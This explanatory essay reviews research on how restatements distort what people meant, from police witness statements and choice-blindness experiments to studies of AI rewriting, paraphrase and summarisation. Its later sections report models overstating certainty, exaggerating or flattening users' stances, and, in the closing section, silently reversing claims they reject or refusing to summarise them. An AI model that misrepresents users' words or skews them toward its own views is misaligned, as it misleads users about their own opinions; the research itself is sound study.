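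That assurance may show how officers add content without intending to deceive. A court will want to know whether the witness had a clear view, and Milne and colleagues suggest that officers write with an idea of what makes a good statement. Officers may also unconsciously favour details that fit their expectations of how such crimes happen. They have to listen, think of questions and take notes at once, which makes it harder to remember what the witness said. They can also make source-monitoring errors of their own, attributing to one witness something they heard from another.

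The study is small, and the interviews date from a 2001 evaluation, although Milne and colleagues argue that practice has barely changed since. One researcher coded all the cases, and a second checked four of them and agreed almost completely. A detail that a witness gave before the recorder was running would count as an addition, so some of the 252 may be details that witnesses actually gave.

The omissions, at least, are consistent with other research. Milne and colleagues cite a study in which 13 American investigators interviewed a mock witness and then left 68% of what the witness had told them out of their reports. Another study looked at 20 real interviews with children and found that notes the interviewers considered verbatim were missing a quarter of the relevant details. Omissions can change the meaning of what remains, though their harm is less obvious than that of additions. Without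 "I didn't actually see any damage", for example, a reader may assume that the witness saw some.

Every witness in the study signed the statement as accurate, but nobody tested later whether they had come to believe the officer's additions. Milne and colleagues point out how this could happen. A case can take a long time to reach court, and witnesses may reread their statement before they testify. By then their memory of the event will have faded, and they will see the added detail written in the first person above their signature.

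They propose recording interviews on video so that anyone can check the witness's actual words. A recording helps less if people then rely on a written summary of it, including one drafted by an AI system.

### Why agreeing is the easier reply

A witness who notices a mistake in the restatement still has to point it out. Heritage and Watson's *Formulations as conversational objects* (1979) describes how a formulation preserves, deletes and transforms parts of what was said. The officers' phrase "gang of youths" preserves the fact that there were several young people, deletes "few", and transforms a casual word for them into one that suggests a threat.

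Professionals can do this as part of their job. Roca-Cuberes found that psychiatrists use formulations to turn what patients tell them into a psychiatric problem. A psychiatrist needs to do something like this to make a diagnosis, just as an officer needs to produce a usable statement. The patient or witness then has about a second to decide whether the professional's version still matches what they meant.

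Conversation already favours confirming a formulation, and research on how people fix mistakes suggests another reason why errors survive. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, found that people mostly correct their own mistakes and much less often correct other people's. This usually works well, because the person who misspoke tends to notice. But an interviewer who restates an account wrongly doesn't know it, so the error is fixed only if the witness corrects the interviewer.

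Disagreeing also takes more work, because a witness who says "no" will almost always have to explain what they did mean. Someone who struggled to express it the first time has to try again with the interviewer's wording in their head. A summary that is 90% right may be especially hard to reject, since "yes" is nearly true and the remaining 10% may not seem worth correcting.

### Steering without adding anything

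Counsellors constantly repeat or rephrase what a client has just said, which shows that they are listening and encourages the client to go on. This is called reflection, and police interviewers use it too. UK government guidance gives the example of a witness who says "I didn't like it when he did that" and an interviewer who replies "You didn't like it". The reply adds nothing, but it repeats the feeling and leaves out what the man did, so the witness is more likely to talk about the feeling next. The guidance warns that interviewers may signal approval or disapproval without realising it.

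Carl Rogers, the founder of non-directive counselling, meant to follow his clients without steering them. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed recordings of one long and successful therapy that Rogers had conducted. Rogers responded with more empathy and warmth to some kinds of remark than to others, and over time the client made most of the favoured kinds more often. Truax took this as evidence that Rogers was rewarding certain kinds of talk, probably without meaning to. The evidence is weak because there was only one client and no comparison group. The client was also getting better, which may have changed how the client talked regardless of what Rogers did.

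If Truax was right, though, checking each restatement for accuracy would miss part of the problem. Suppose someone complains about their hours, their commute and their manager, and the listener accurately restates only the remarks about the manager. After half an hour, the speaker may be talking only about the manager and may conclude that the manager was the main problem all along.

### What a participant's approval proves

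Researchers who interview people about their lives also use a closing review, called member checking. They send participants a transcript or a summary of the findings and ask whether it is right. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, in their 1985 textbook *Naturalistic Inquiry*, considered this the most important way to make such research credible. The reasoning is that participants know best what they meant.

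Approval is still hard to interpret. A participant may skim the summary and reply "looks good" to be helpful. They may defer to the researcher as the expert, or approve a version that makes them sound wiser than they felt. They may also recognise themselves in the summary because reading it has changed how they see the experience. Their approval is then sincere, but the researcher can't tell from it whether the summary matched what the participant thought during the interview.

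When a participant rejects a remark, the reason is also unclear, since they may have been misquoted, changed their mind or come to regret being so frank. Specific corrections are more informative than a general yes or no. Someone who writes "I was tired, I wasn't angry" has clearly read the sentence and compared it with what they meant. If a participant sends no corrections, the researcher can't tell whether they read an accurate summary carefully or a bad one carelessly. The researcher could check by putting a deliberate mistake in the summary and seeing who objects.

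## Do people notice when their own answers are altered?

Since 2005, psychologists have run experiments in which they ask people to choose between options or answer questions, secretly alter the responses, and hand them back as if they were unchanged. People often fail to notice, which psychologists call choice blindness. These experiments altered people's recorded choices and answers, not summaries of them.

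In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face instead.

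Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Including everyone who later said they had noticed something raised the figure to 26% at most. The similarity of the two faces made no difference overall. Participants noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but they still immediately noticed no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces.

Participants also gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know whether an explanation was for a real or a swapped choice found both kinds equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some reasons fitted only the face in the participant's hand, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others could only refer to the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give made-up reasons.

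People have little at stake when they choose between two strangers' faces. Researchers have since tried the method on more serious subjects, including moral views, financial decisions and people's ratings of AI outputs.

### Can altered answers change how people vote?

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tried the method on voters near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Each of 160 people marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line running from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right-wing one. They then marked how far they agreed with twelve policies that divided the coalitions, such as higher petrol taxes.

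The experimenter watched 113 of these people answer and secretly filled in a matching sheet for each one, with answers that favoured the other side. The sheet had glue on the back and lay hidden under a notebook. When the participant handed over the questionnaire, the experimenter put the notebook on top, and the false sheet stuck over the real answers. The participant then had to justify some of the answers on the false sheet.

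The experimenters altered about seven answers per person and discussed about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected a trick.

The experimenter and the participant then added up the answers to see which coalition they favoured. This total was in effect a summary of what the participant had supposedly said, and 92% of participants accepted a total that conflicted with their original position. They had already let most of the altered answers stand and had helped add them up, which makes the high acceptance rate less surprising.

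When participants then marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 mm toward the altered total, compared with 1.7 mm toward the real total in a control group of 47. One in ten switched coalitions, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6% went from being undecided to supporting one, so about 35% changed category. Hall and colleagues describe 48% as willing to consider changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. The experimenters revealed the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the shift would have lasted until election day.

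In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) adapted the study for Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off and got a different result. In face-to-face interviews with 56 people, participants missed 60% of the altered answers they discussed, yet nobody who had named a candidate switched. At the Swedish rate, about five would have switched. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, participants missed 55% of the alterations, but only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

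The online version was a weaker test than the Swedish one. It altered only two answers per person and moved them just past the middle of the scale. Participants read that a complex algorithm had placed them closer to the other candidate, rather than helping to add up the answers. The face-to-face interviews followed the Swedish procedure much more closely, so their result is harder to dismiss. Those participants mostly said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. Many Swedes who held firm also cited their ideology or how they had voted before. People can therefore accept a false record of their opinions on several policies and still keep the loyalty that decides their vote.

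### Do the changes last, and does explaining them matter?

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, followed people for a week. In their first experiment, 140 people rated twelve political proposals on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants read each of the four proposals aloud and stated their answer, for example that they agreed to some extent. Half of them, chosen at random, also explained why they held that view. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

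Participants rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. Both groups' attitudes had shifted, and the shift was still there after a week. It was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 232 people. Because the researchers chose at random who gave reasons, the extra shift probably came from the explaining. Strandberg and colleagues point to older research in which people who argued for a position moved toward it more than people who stayed passive.

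An assistant might say "so you feel undervalued by your manager" and then ask "what makes you feel that way?" The question sounds open, but to answer it the user has to give reasons for something the assistant added. If the Swedish result applies to these conversations, the follow-up question could change the user's view more than the restatement did.

Altered reports of people's own feelings can have lasting effects too. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2011 study by Harald Merckelbach and colleagues in which people rated how often they had psychological symptoms such as excessive worrying. The researchers secretly raised some of the ratings and asked people to elaborate on them. More than 60% of participants didn't notice. A week later, these people rated the altered symptoms higher than symptoms the researchers had left alone. However, Strandberg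 and colleagues cite an experiment by Taya and colleagues in which swapped faces affected people's preferences at first but not a week later.

### What happens to memory when witnesses see an altered report?

Nobody tested what the English and Welsh witnesses remembered after they signed statements containing officers' additions. Kevin Cochran, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues ran that kind of test in two online experiments published in 2016. They introduced the term "memory blindness" for cases where people fail to notice a change to their own account of an event and their memory then shifts toward the altered version.

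Cochran (2015) describes the first experiment in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*. The analysis covered 165 students who watched a slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions about it on 15-point scales. Later they saw their answers, but Cochran had moved three of them by four points. For example, a student who had put the thief's height at 5'10" might see 6'0". Each answer came with a follow-up question to make students think about it, such as what brand the thief's jacket was. After a break, the students answered the original ten questions again.

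Students repeated 59% of their unaltered answers exactly, but only 39% of the altered ones. When they changed an altered answer, they moved it toward the alteration 81.5% of the time. The average movement was about one point of the four, so the alterations influenced students' answers but usually didn't replace them.

Cochran told half of the students that the answers came from another participant. On one measure, the alterations had no more effect on students who believed the answers were their own than on those who believed they were someone else's. On the other, the effect was stronger when the answers seemed to be someone else's. Cochran suggests that people can spot changes to their own report because they remember making it, whereas they have nothing to compare a stranger's report with. These results are evidence against the idea that added content is most persuasive when it appears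 as the person's own view. They may not apply to AI, because the students had no reason to doubt another witness, while a user may well doubt an assistant's guess about their feelings.

In the second experiment, people watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of a six-person photo line-up. The researchers later showed some of them a different face and presented it as the one they had picked. Over half of these people missed the switch. When they saw the line-up again, 35% of all those shown a switched face changed their original choice, significantly more than in the control group. The figure was 54% among those who missed the switch and 13% among those who noticed it. Most people who changed their choice picked the face the researchers had switched in.

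Other line-up experiments have found much smaller effects. Anna Sagana and colleagues ran a series of experiments with filmed crimes, and at most 6% of participants missed a switch. A day later, only two of 37 people chose someone different, and neither picked the planted face.

Cochran and colleagues also discuss a real case from 2003, in which someone shot Sheryl Hilde and her husband at a campsite. In hospital, Hilde couldn't pick Samuel Lawson out of a line-up. Police then asked her leading questions, and she eventually said the shooter was a man she had seen at the campsite, who was Lawson. Weeks later she had no memory of that interview, but after reviewing her answers she came to believe that Lawson was the shooter. She testified that she "always knew it was him". A court convicted Lawson in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. The leading questions had shaped Hilde's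 answers as she gave them, and nobody altered them afterwards, but the record of those answers later seemed to confirm that Lawson was the shooter. We can't tell from a single case how much that record contributed to her certainty.

### How much of the memory effect is real?

In *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017), 54 people watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with twenty statements about it, such as "the older man wears glasses". The experimenters used removable stickers to alter three answers, then asked participants to justify the answers now on the sheet. Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, but 72% of them missed at least one.

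Participants then filled in a new questionnaire about the film. Their answers changed toward the alteration in 68% of the cases where they had missed one. Only 19% of the answers that the experimenters had not altered changed at all.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because it selects the people who missed the alteration. They were probably less sure of that detail to begin with, so they might have answered differently the second time anyway. Suppose 40 out of 100 answers are shaky and the other 60 are firm. When people answer again, they change half of the shaky answers and none of the firm ones, so 20% of the answers change without any alterations. Now suppose experimenters alter all 100 answers, and people catch every alteration to a firm answer but miss every alteration to a shaky one. People will then change 50% of the answers whose alterations they missed, even if the alterations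 have no effect on memory.

It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, whether or not people noticed the alteration. Stille and colleagues' main analysis seems to have covered 92 altered answers, of which people missed 40, and 92 unaltered answers. About 28 of the 40 changed. Even if none of the corrected answers changed, that is 30% of all altered answers, compared with 19% of unaltered ones. By this rough estimate, the gap is at least 11 percentage points, compared with 49 in the headline figures. It is probably wider than 11, since some of the corrected answers are likely to have changed too.

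The way Stille and colleagues counted changes also affects the comparison. If a participant had first disagreed with a statement and the experimenters changed this to "agree", a later "don't know" counted as a shift toward the alteration, which raises the 68%. The 19%, however, includes changes in any direction, which makes the unaltered answers look less stable than they should for this comparison. The new questionnaire also came straight after the discussion, so some people may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told the experimenter. Stille and colleagues accept that this could have influenced the answers, but point out that nearly all participants had been willing to correct something.

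Participants who corrected an altered answer didn't always return to their original one. Of the new marks, 64% were closer to the altered position than the original mark had been, and only 17% matched the original exactly. Careless marking may explain some of this drift, because a mark near the end of a scale has more room to move inward. But a user who objects to an AI's word "undervalued" could also settle on "a bit unappreciated", which is milder and still isn't what they said.

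### Do people accept altered answers because they have forgotten the originals?

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found twenty faces on a scale from 1 to 10. They then altered three ratings by three points and asked participants to explain them. Participants missed 59.5% of these changes. Later, the researchers told participants that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals.

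People recalled about 46% of their ratings exactly, whether or not the researchers had altered them. They did slightly better on alterations they had noticed (52%) than on those they had missed (43%), but the difference could be due to chance. They gave the altered rating in only about 3% of cases, though their recollections drifted slightly toward it. Poor memory alone can't explain why people miss alterations, because many could recall their original answer once they knew there was a reason to try. Sagana and colleagues suggest that people may convince themselves to accept the answer they see.

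The Argentine study also found signs of doubt about altered answers that people accepted. Online participants rated their confidence in each answer before saying whether they wanted to change it. Their confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for alterations they let stand, compared with 80 for similar answers the researchers hadn't altered. Rieznik and colleagues interpret this as unconscious detection. But the study counted anyone who didn't ask to change an answer as having missed the alteration, so some people may have noticed that something was wrong and not bothered to fix it. In either case, asking people how sure they are of an answer might uncover some errors that asking whether it is right would miss.

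### What makes people more likely to notice?

In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues tested milder changes before the 2016 US presidential election. They asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve traits, then moved many answers toward the middle of the scale. One man had marked Clinton as far more experienced than Trump. When he saw a nearly neutral mark instead, he explained that both were experienced in their own fields. The table shows how often people caught alterations in this and the other experiments.

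| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Chosen face | 13% at the time |
| Hall and colleagues | Views on policies | 22% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2018 | Views on policies | About 50% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | Views on policies | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Views on policies | 45% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2020, in person | Views on candidates | 12% |
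| Strandberg and colleagues, 2020, online | Views on candidates | 41% |
| Sagana and colleagues | Ratings of faces | 41% |
| Stille and colleagues | Memories of a film | 61% |

People are more likely to notice a change to an opinion they hold strongly. In the online Argentine study, people caught only about a quarter of the changes to views they held weakly, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for their strongest views. Swedish voters who were more politically engaged were no better at noticing changes. In the 2018 experiments, people with better analytical skills made more corrections, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

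People also seem better at noticing changes to their answers about their own behaviour, at least soon after giving them. In a study by Melanie Sauerland and colleagues, participants reported whether they had ever done things like shoplifting, and the researchers made some answers more incriminating. Participants missed only about 15% of these changes in the same session, but 36% when they saw their altered answers a week later.

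### How close is a swap to a paraphrase?

In most of these experiments, researchers secretly reversed an answer or changed it substantially. A paraphrase usually changes less, so the change may be harder to notice. Stille and colleagues found that people were more likely to miss smaller alterations, although Hall and colleagues found no such pattern. A small change may also affect people's wider views less. In 2020, Strandberg and colleagues found that 94% of in-person participants justified a total that labelled them "open-minded", but their overall ratings of the two candidates were no different from the control group's.

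A chat user also knows that the assistant chose the words of a paraphrase and can blame it for any errors. The Swedish voters, by contrast, saw what looked like their own pen marks on paper. Answers on paper don't normally change, so to object, the voters had to conclude that they had made a mistake. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that their online participants caught more alterations partly because people expect software to go wrong. By that reasoning, users should reject a bad paraphrase more readily than people in these experiments rejected altered answers.

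But people expect a paraphrase to use different words, so different wording isn't a sign of an error in the way that a misplaced mark is. Ambiguous wording also makes it easier to accept a change. When some of Stille and colleagues' participants had to explain an altered answer about whether the older man "jumps into the car and drives away", they decided they had meant only that he jumped in. A user could similarly read "undervalued" loosely enough to cover being tired of the job.

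The swaps also conflicted with answers people had already given. But content that an AI adds often doesn't conflict with anything the user said, as with the manager in the job example, so there is less to alert the user.

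## Do AI restatements alter what people meant, and do people approve them anyway?

In the choice blindness experiments, researchers altered people's answers on purpose and hid the change. AI models alter text as a normal part of rewriting it, and users know that a model chose the words. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still approve the altered text.

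In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, which wrote its own paragraph. They told participants to edit this paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants then chose which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

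### How often did writers approve the AI's version?

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were small. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

Writers usually preferred the AI paragraph even when the model's only input was their rating of a proposal, such as 80 out of 100. The model then had to make up the reasons. Some probably matched the writer's own, since people tend to use the same arguments on familiar issues, but the rest were additions. The writers were in a good position to notice these, because they had just set out their own reasons.

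They also had little at stake, because nobody would hold them to the paragraph. Röttger and colleagues accept that people may check AI text more carefully when it matters.

### How did the AI paragraphs change the impression people gave?

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main comparison left out cases where the writer preferred their own version. On 100-point scales, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry in the AI versions. Readers found the AI paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative.

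A shift of 4.5 points in extremity might not matter much to any one writer, but individual errors wouldn't cancel out across many users, because the three models never produced significant shifts in opposite directions on any scale.

The size of the shifts depended on the information the model was given. The table shows the average change across 20 scales, ignoring direction.

| What the model received | Average shift (points) |
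|---|---|
| Rating only | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to improve it | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.8 |

An assistant that restates a long, detailed message should therefore distort it less than one that expands a few words. But even when an AI was simply asked to rewrite a finished paragraph, it changed how the writer came across.

In a follow-up with 7,996 new readers, the AI paragraphs were also more persuasive than the writers' own, but only when the two versions differed a lot. Weak originals may partly explain this, because the AI tended to change the impression most when the writer's own paragraph was poor.

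All these results concern how writers appeared to other people. Röttger and colleagues did not ask the writers for their opinions again, so the study shows that they accepted the paragraphs but can't show whether they adopted the views in them. A writer who approved an overstated paragraph may have kept their original view.

### Were the AI paragraphs simply better put?

A more charitable explanation for the high approval is that many people find it hard to write down what they think, and a model may do it better. If someone feels sure of their opinion but writes hesitantly, a paragraph that makes them sound more confident is more accurate than their own.

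Some of the results fit this explanation. The AI versions raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had made them seem unusually unsure (10th percentile), but by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed very sure (90th percentile). Writers also said they would welcome help with clarity, and the AI paragraphs were clearer.

Röttger and colleagues could test the explanation further because writers had answered some of the same questions about themselves, including how confident they were. If the AI had brought out what writers really thought, readers' impressions should have moved closer to the writers' own answers, but they became less accurate. This is an overall result, so the AI may still have served some writers well, and readers and writers may use a 100-point scale differently. Still, it suggests that the AI paragraphs were usually a worse guide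 to writers' views than what the writers had written themselves.

Writers may still have approved the paragraphs because they were better worded. Paragraphs that made a writer seem more extreme also tended to make them seem clearer and more confident, so a writer who chose the clearer version often chose the more extreme one too. Their approval would then be a sincere judgement of the writing, but weak evidence that the content was right.

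Another experiment suggests that people can be satisfied with text that doesn't sound like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. People who had the model write much of their essay found it less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

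### Can a warning or a better prompt prevent the distortion?

Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate how acceptable they would find various effects of AI help. On average, writers rated seeming clearer at 81 out of 100 but seeming more politically extreme at 35. They were therefore approving paragraphs with an effect they said they didn't want.

Writers in the first study may not have known about the effect, so the researchers ran a second study with 669 new writers. Some saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and make people seem less open to changing their views. Others read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, read both messages, or saw no pop-up. Writers who saw a message had to acknowledge it before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. None of the messages reliably changed how often writers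 edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers prefer the AI text. However, the warning described a general tendency and didn't point to anything in the paragraph on the screen. A writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not see which sentence exaggerates their view.

A third study, with 769 writers, tried to fix the problem in the model. The AI wrote all its paragraphs from bullet points, and without extra instructions they made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The researchers then added a 113-word instruction that described the problem, said that most writers dislike it and told the model to preserve the writer's stance. This reduced the shift to 6.2 points, but the reduction could be due to chance.

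A method called reranking worked better, cutting the shift to 3.4 points, less than half of what it had been. The model wrote ten versions of each paragraph. One scoring model, trained on the ratings from the first study, predicted how extreme each version would seem to readers. A second scoring model used the bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The system then picked the version whose score was closest to the one predicted for the writer's paragraph, penalizing overstatement more than understatement.

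But writers liked these paragraphs less, preferring the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. This is probably because the AI's boost to how clear and confident they seemed had also shrunk, by about 27%. A company that chose between the two systems by asking users which paragraph they preferred would pick the one that distorts their views more.

### What changes when a model is only supposed to edit or paraphrase?

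Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed people's claims even when asked only to correct grammar, which shouldn't require new content the way turning bullet points into a paragraph does. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, with instructions ranging from general improvement to grammar corrections only.

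One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A grammar edit by Claude Haiku changed these to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and a claim that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reversed the student's reason, removed "perhaps" and added a condition. The passage now has a reason in favour of the cars followed by a conclusion against them, but it reads smoothly, and a student checking only for grammar might well approve it.

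The models also had an expert's comments on each essay, which may have led them to go beyond the instruction. But the students had the same comments when they revised their own essays, and they made much smaller changes. Their use of each type of word typically changed by less than 5%. Models that were told to make minimal edits cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%, which made the essays less personal.

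Newer models may keep the content better. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The rewrites averaged 0.84 to 0.90 on a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. But such scores mostly reflect what a text is about, and might hardly change if a model swapped "perks" and "drawbacks".

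The rewrites of people's stories about their own lives also used fewer words such as "because", more abstract nouns such as "realization" and more phrases that look back on events, such as "I now realize". They made people who had been describing what happened sound as if they had already made sense of it. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the overall change in style by about a third.

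Paraphrases can also make people sound more certain than they were. "I think my manager might be annoyed with me" could become "your manager is annoyed with you". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in paraphrases of sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Across five models, 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24% to 38% of the medical ones sounded more or less certain than the original. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

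GPT-5.4 mini made these judgements. It agreed with the average view of human raters better than a typical rater did. But the raters agreed only weakly with each other, so many of the changes must have been subtle.

Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the medical sentences, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each changed about 19%. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, changed only 11%.

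When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the original certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the certainty fell only from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which would help if the results were averaged over many users. An individual user would still have a 40% chance of getting a paraphrase that expressed too much or too little certainty.

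Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round and then stabilised. An assistant that keeps summarising its own summaries in a long conversation could gradually erase a user's doubts in the same way.

### Do moderate opinions survive?

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, gave models one of five positions on a proposal, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument that expressed it. The same model then read the argument, with no record of the first step, and judged which position it expressed. Across 112 proposals, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

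GPT-5.4 managed 59%, less than the older GPT-4.1 at 69%. Nearly all its errors involved people who were neutral or had moderate views.

| Original position | How often GPT-5.4 recovered it |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

About 82% of the moderate positions came back as strong positions on the same side. Either the argument had overstated the position or the model had misread a moderate argument as a strong one. To find out which, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon AI. When the original position was "disagree", most readers correctly saw moderate disagreement, so the model had misread the arguments as strong disagreement. When it was "agree", all 20 arguments supported the wrong side, so the mistake was in the writing. The test covered only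 one proposal, and the readers often disagreed with each other.

The misreading matters more for restatements, because an assistant has to interpret what a user said before restating it. It could tell a user with a mild complaint that they are furious. Models that reason for longer may do better, since GPT-5.4 recovered 78% of positions when the researchers told it to check its work like an outside reviewer and gave it more time to reason.

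Abdulhai and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. Essays on whether money leads to happiness were 69% more likely to take no side when people had the model write much of the text than when they wrote without AI. The people who relied on the model chose to do so, and they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. They may also not have told it what they thought. The models in the other two studies were given a position to express and tended to exaggerate it, whereas a model given only a question may default to a balanced answer. Both exaggeration and balance can misrepresent the person who approves the text.

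### What do summaries leave out?

A summary can also mislead without adding anything. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. A fifth model classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's classification differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and no more than 4% of any model's summaries switched between positive and negative.

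One reviewer called a tablet fun and useful for the price and still enjoyed it most of the time, but was returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary kept the complaints and the return but dropped most of the praise, and the classification changed from neutral to negative. Everything in the summary came from the review, so checking for added content would not have caught the omission. People could disagree about whether the summary misrepresents a reviewer who was returning the tablet, and a figure like 21.86% includes many such cases.

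The models in that study were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two small Llama models and Phi-3 mini, all well behind current ones. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared 27 systems with human writers on framing, which means presenting events in a way that favours a particular interpretation. Most of the systems were also older, but they included GPT-4. For example, a human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while one system wrote that a "growing scandal" had hit the country.

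Human writers framed about 53% of the political stories and 31% of those about health and science. Larger models often framed more stories than people did in both categories, while smaller ones often framed fewer, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. A faithful summary is hard for anyone to write, as the human figures and the police statements from England and Wales show.

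AI summaries may represent people with unusual views least well. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes life, and asked people whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Each AI summary covered many people, so some loss was unavoidable, but every model's summaries were worse at representing the opinions of those who said yes.

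### Do models pull people's words toward their own views?

Some distortions seem to depend on the model's own leanings. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, every model's edits pushed essays toward support for self-driving cars. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models rewriting opinionated texts occasionally reverse the writer's position, mostly in the direction of the model's own bias. In one set of texts about abortion, rewriting turned 16.6% of those opposing it into texts supporting it, but only 1.7% of those supporting it into texts opposing it.

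Belem and colleagues found no such pattern in how models changed the certainty of scientific claims. They asked models how much they agreed with each claim and compared the answers with the changes the models had made. The two were barely related, so a model may make a claim sound more certain whether or not it says it agrees.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether models' own beliefs affect their summaries. They wrote pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the documents with claims it would accept, but only 67% of those with claims it would reject. When a claim was unsafe or socially sensitive, it often refused to summarise the document, which a user would at least notice. Other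 models more often reversed the claim without saying so.

Much of this behaviour came from the training stage in which developers show a model pairs of answers and teach it to prefer one. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, the gap between the two kinds of document grew from 4 to 31 percentage points during that stage. The gap halved when the researchers repeated the stage on their own model, using pairs rebuilt so that the preferred answer was the faithful summary.

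The effect was much smaller for questions of opinion. When asked directly for a summary, every model was faithful to at least 87% of the documents on political, moral or unsettled scientific questions, presumably because it had no firm position on them. This suggests that a model is unlikely to rewrite a user's political opinion just because its own answer would differ, though it might still rewrite a statement it would label false or harmful.

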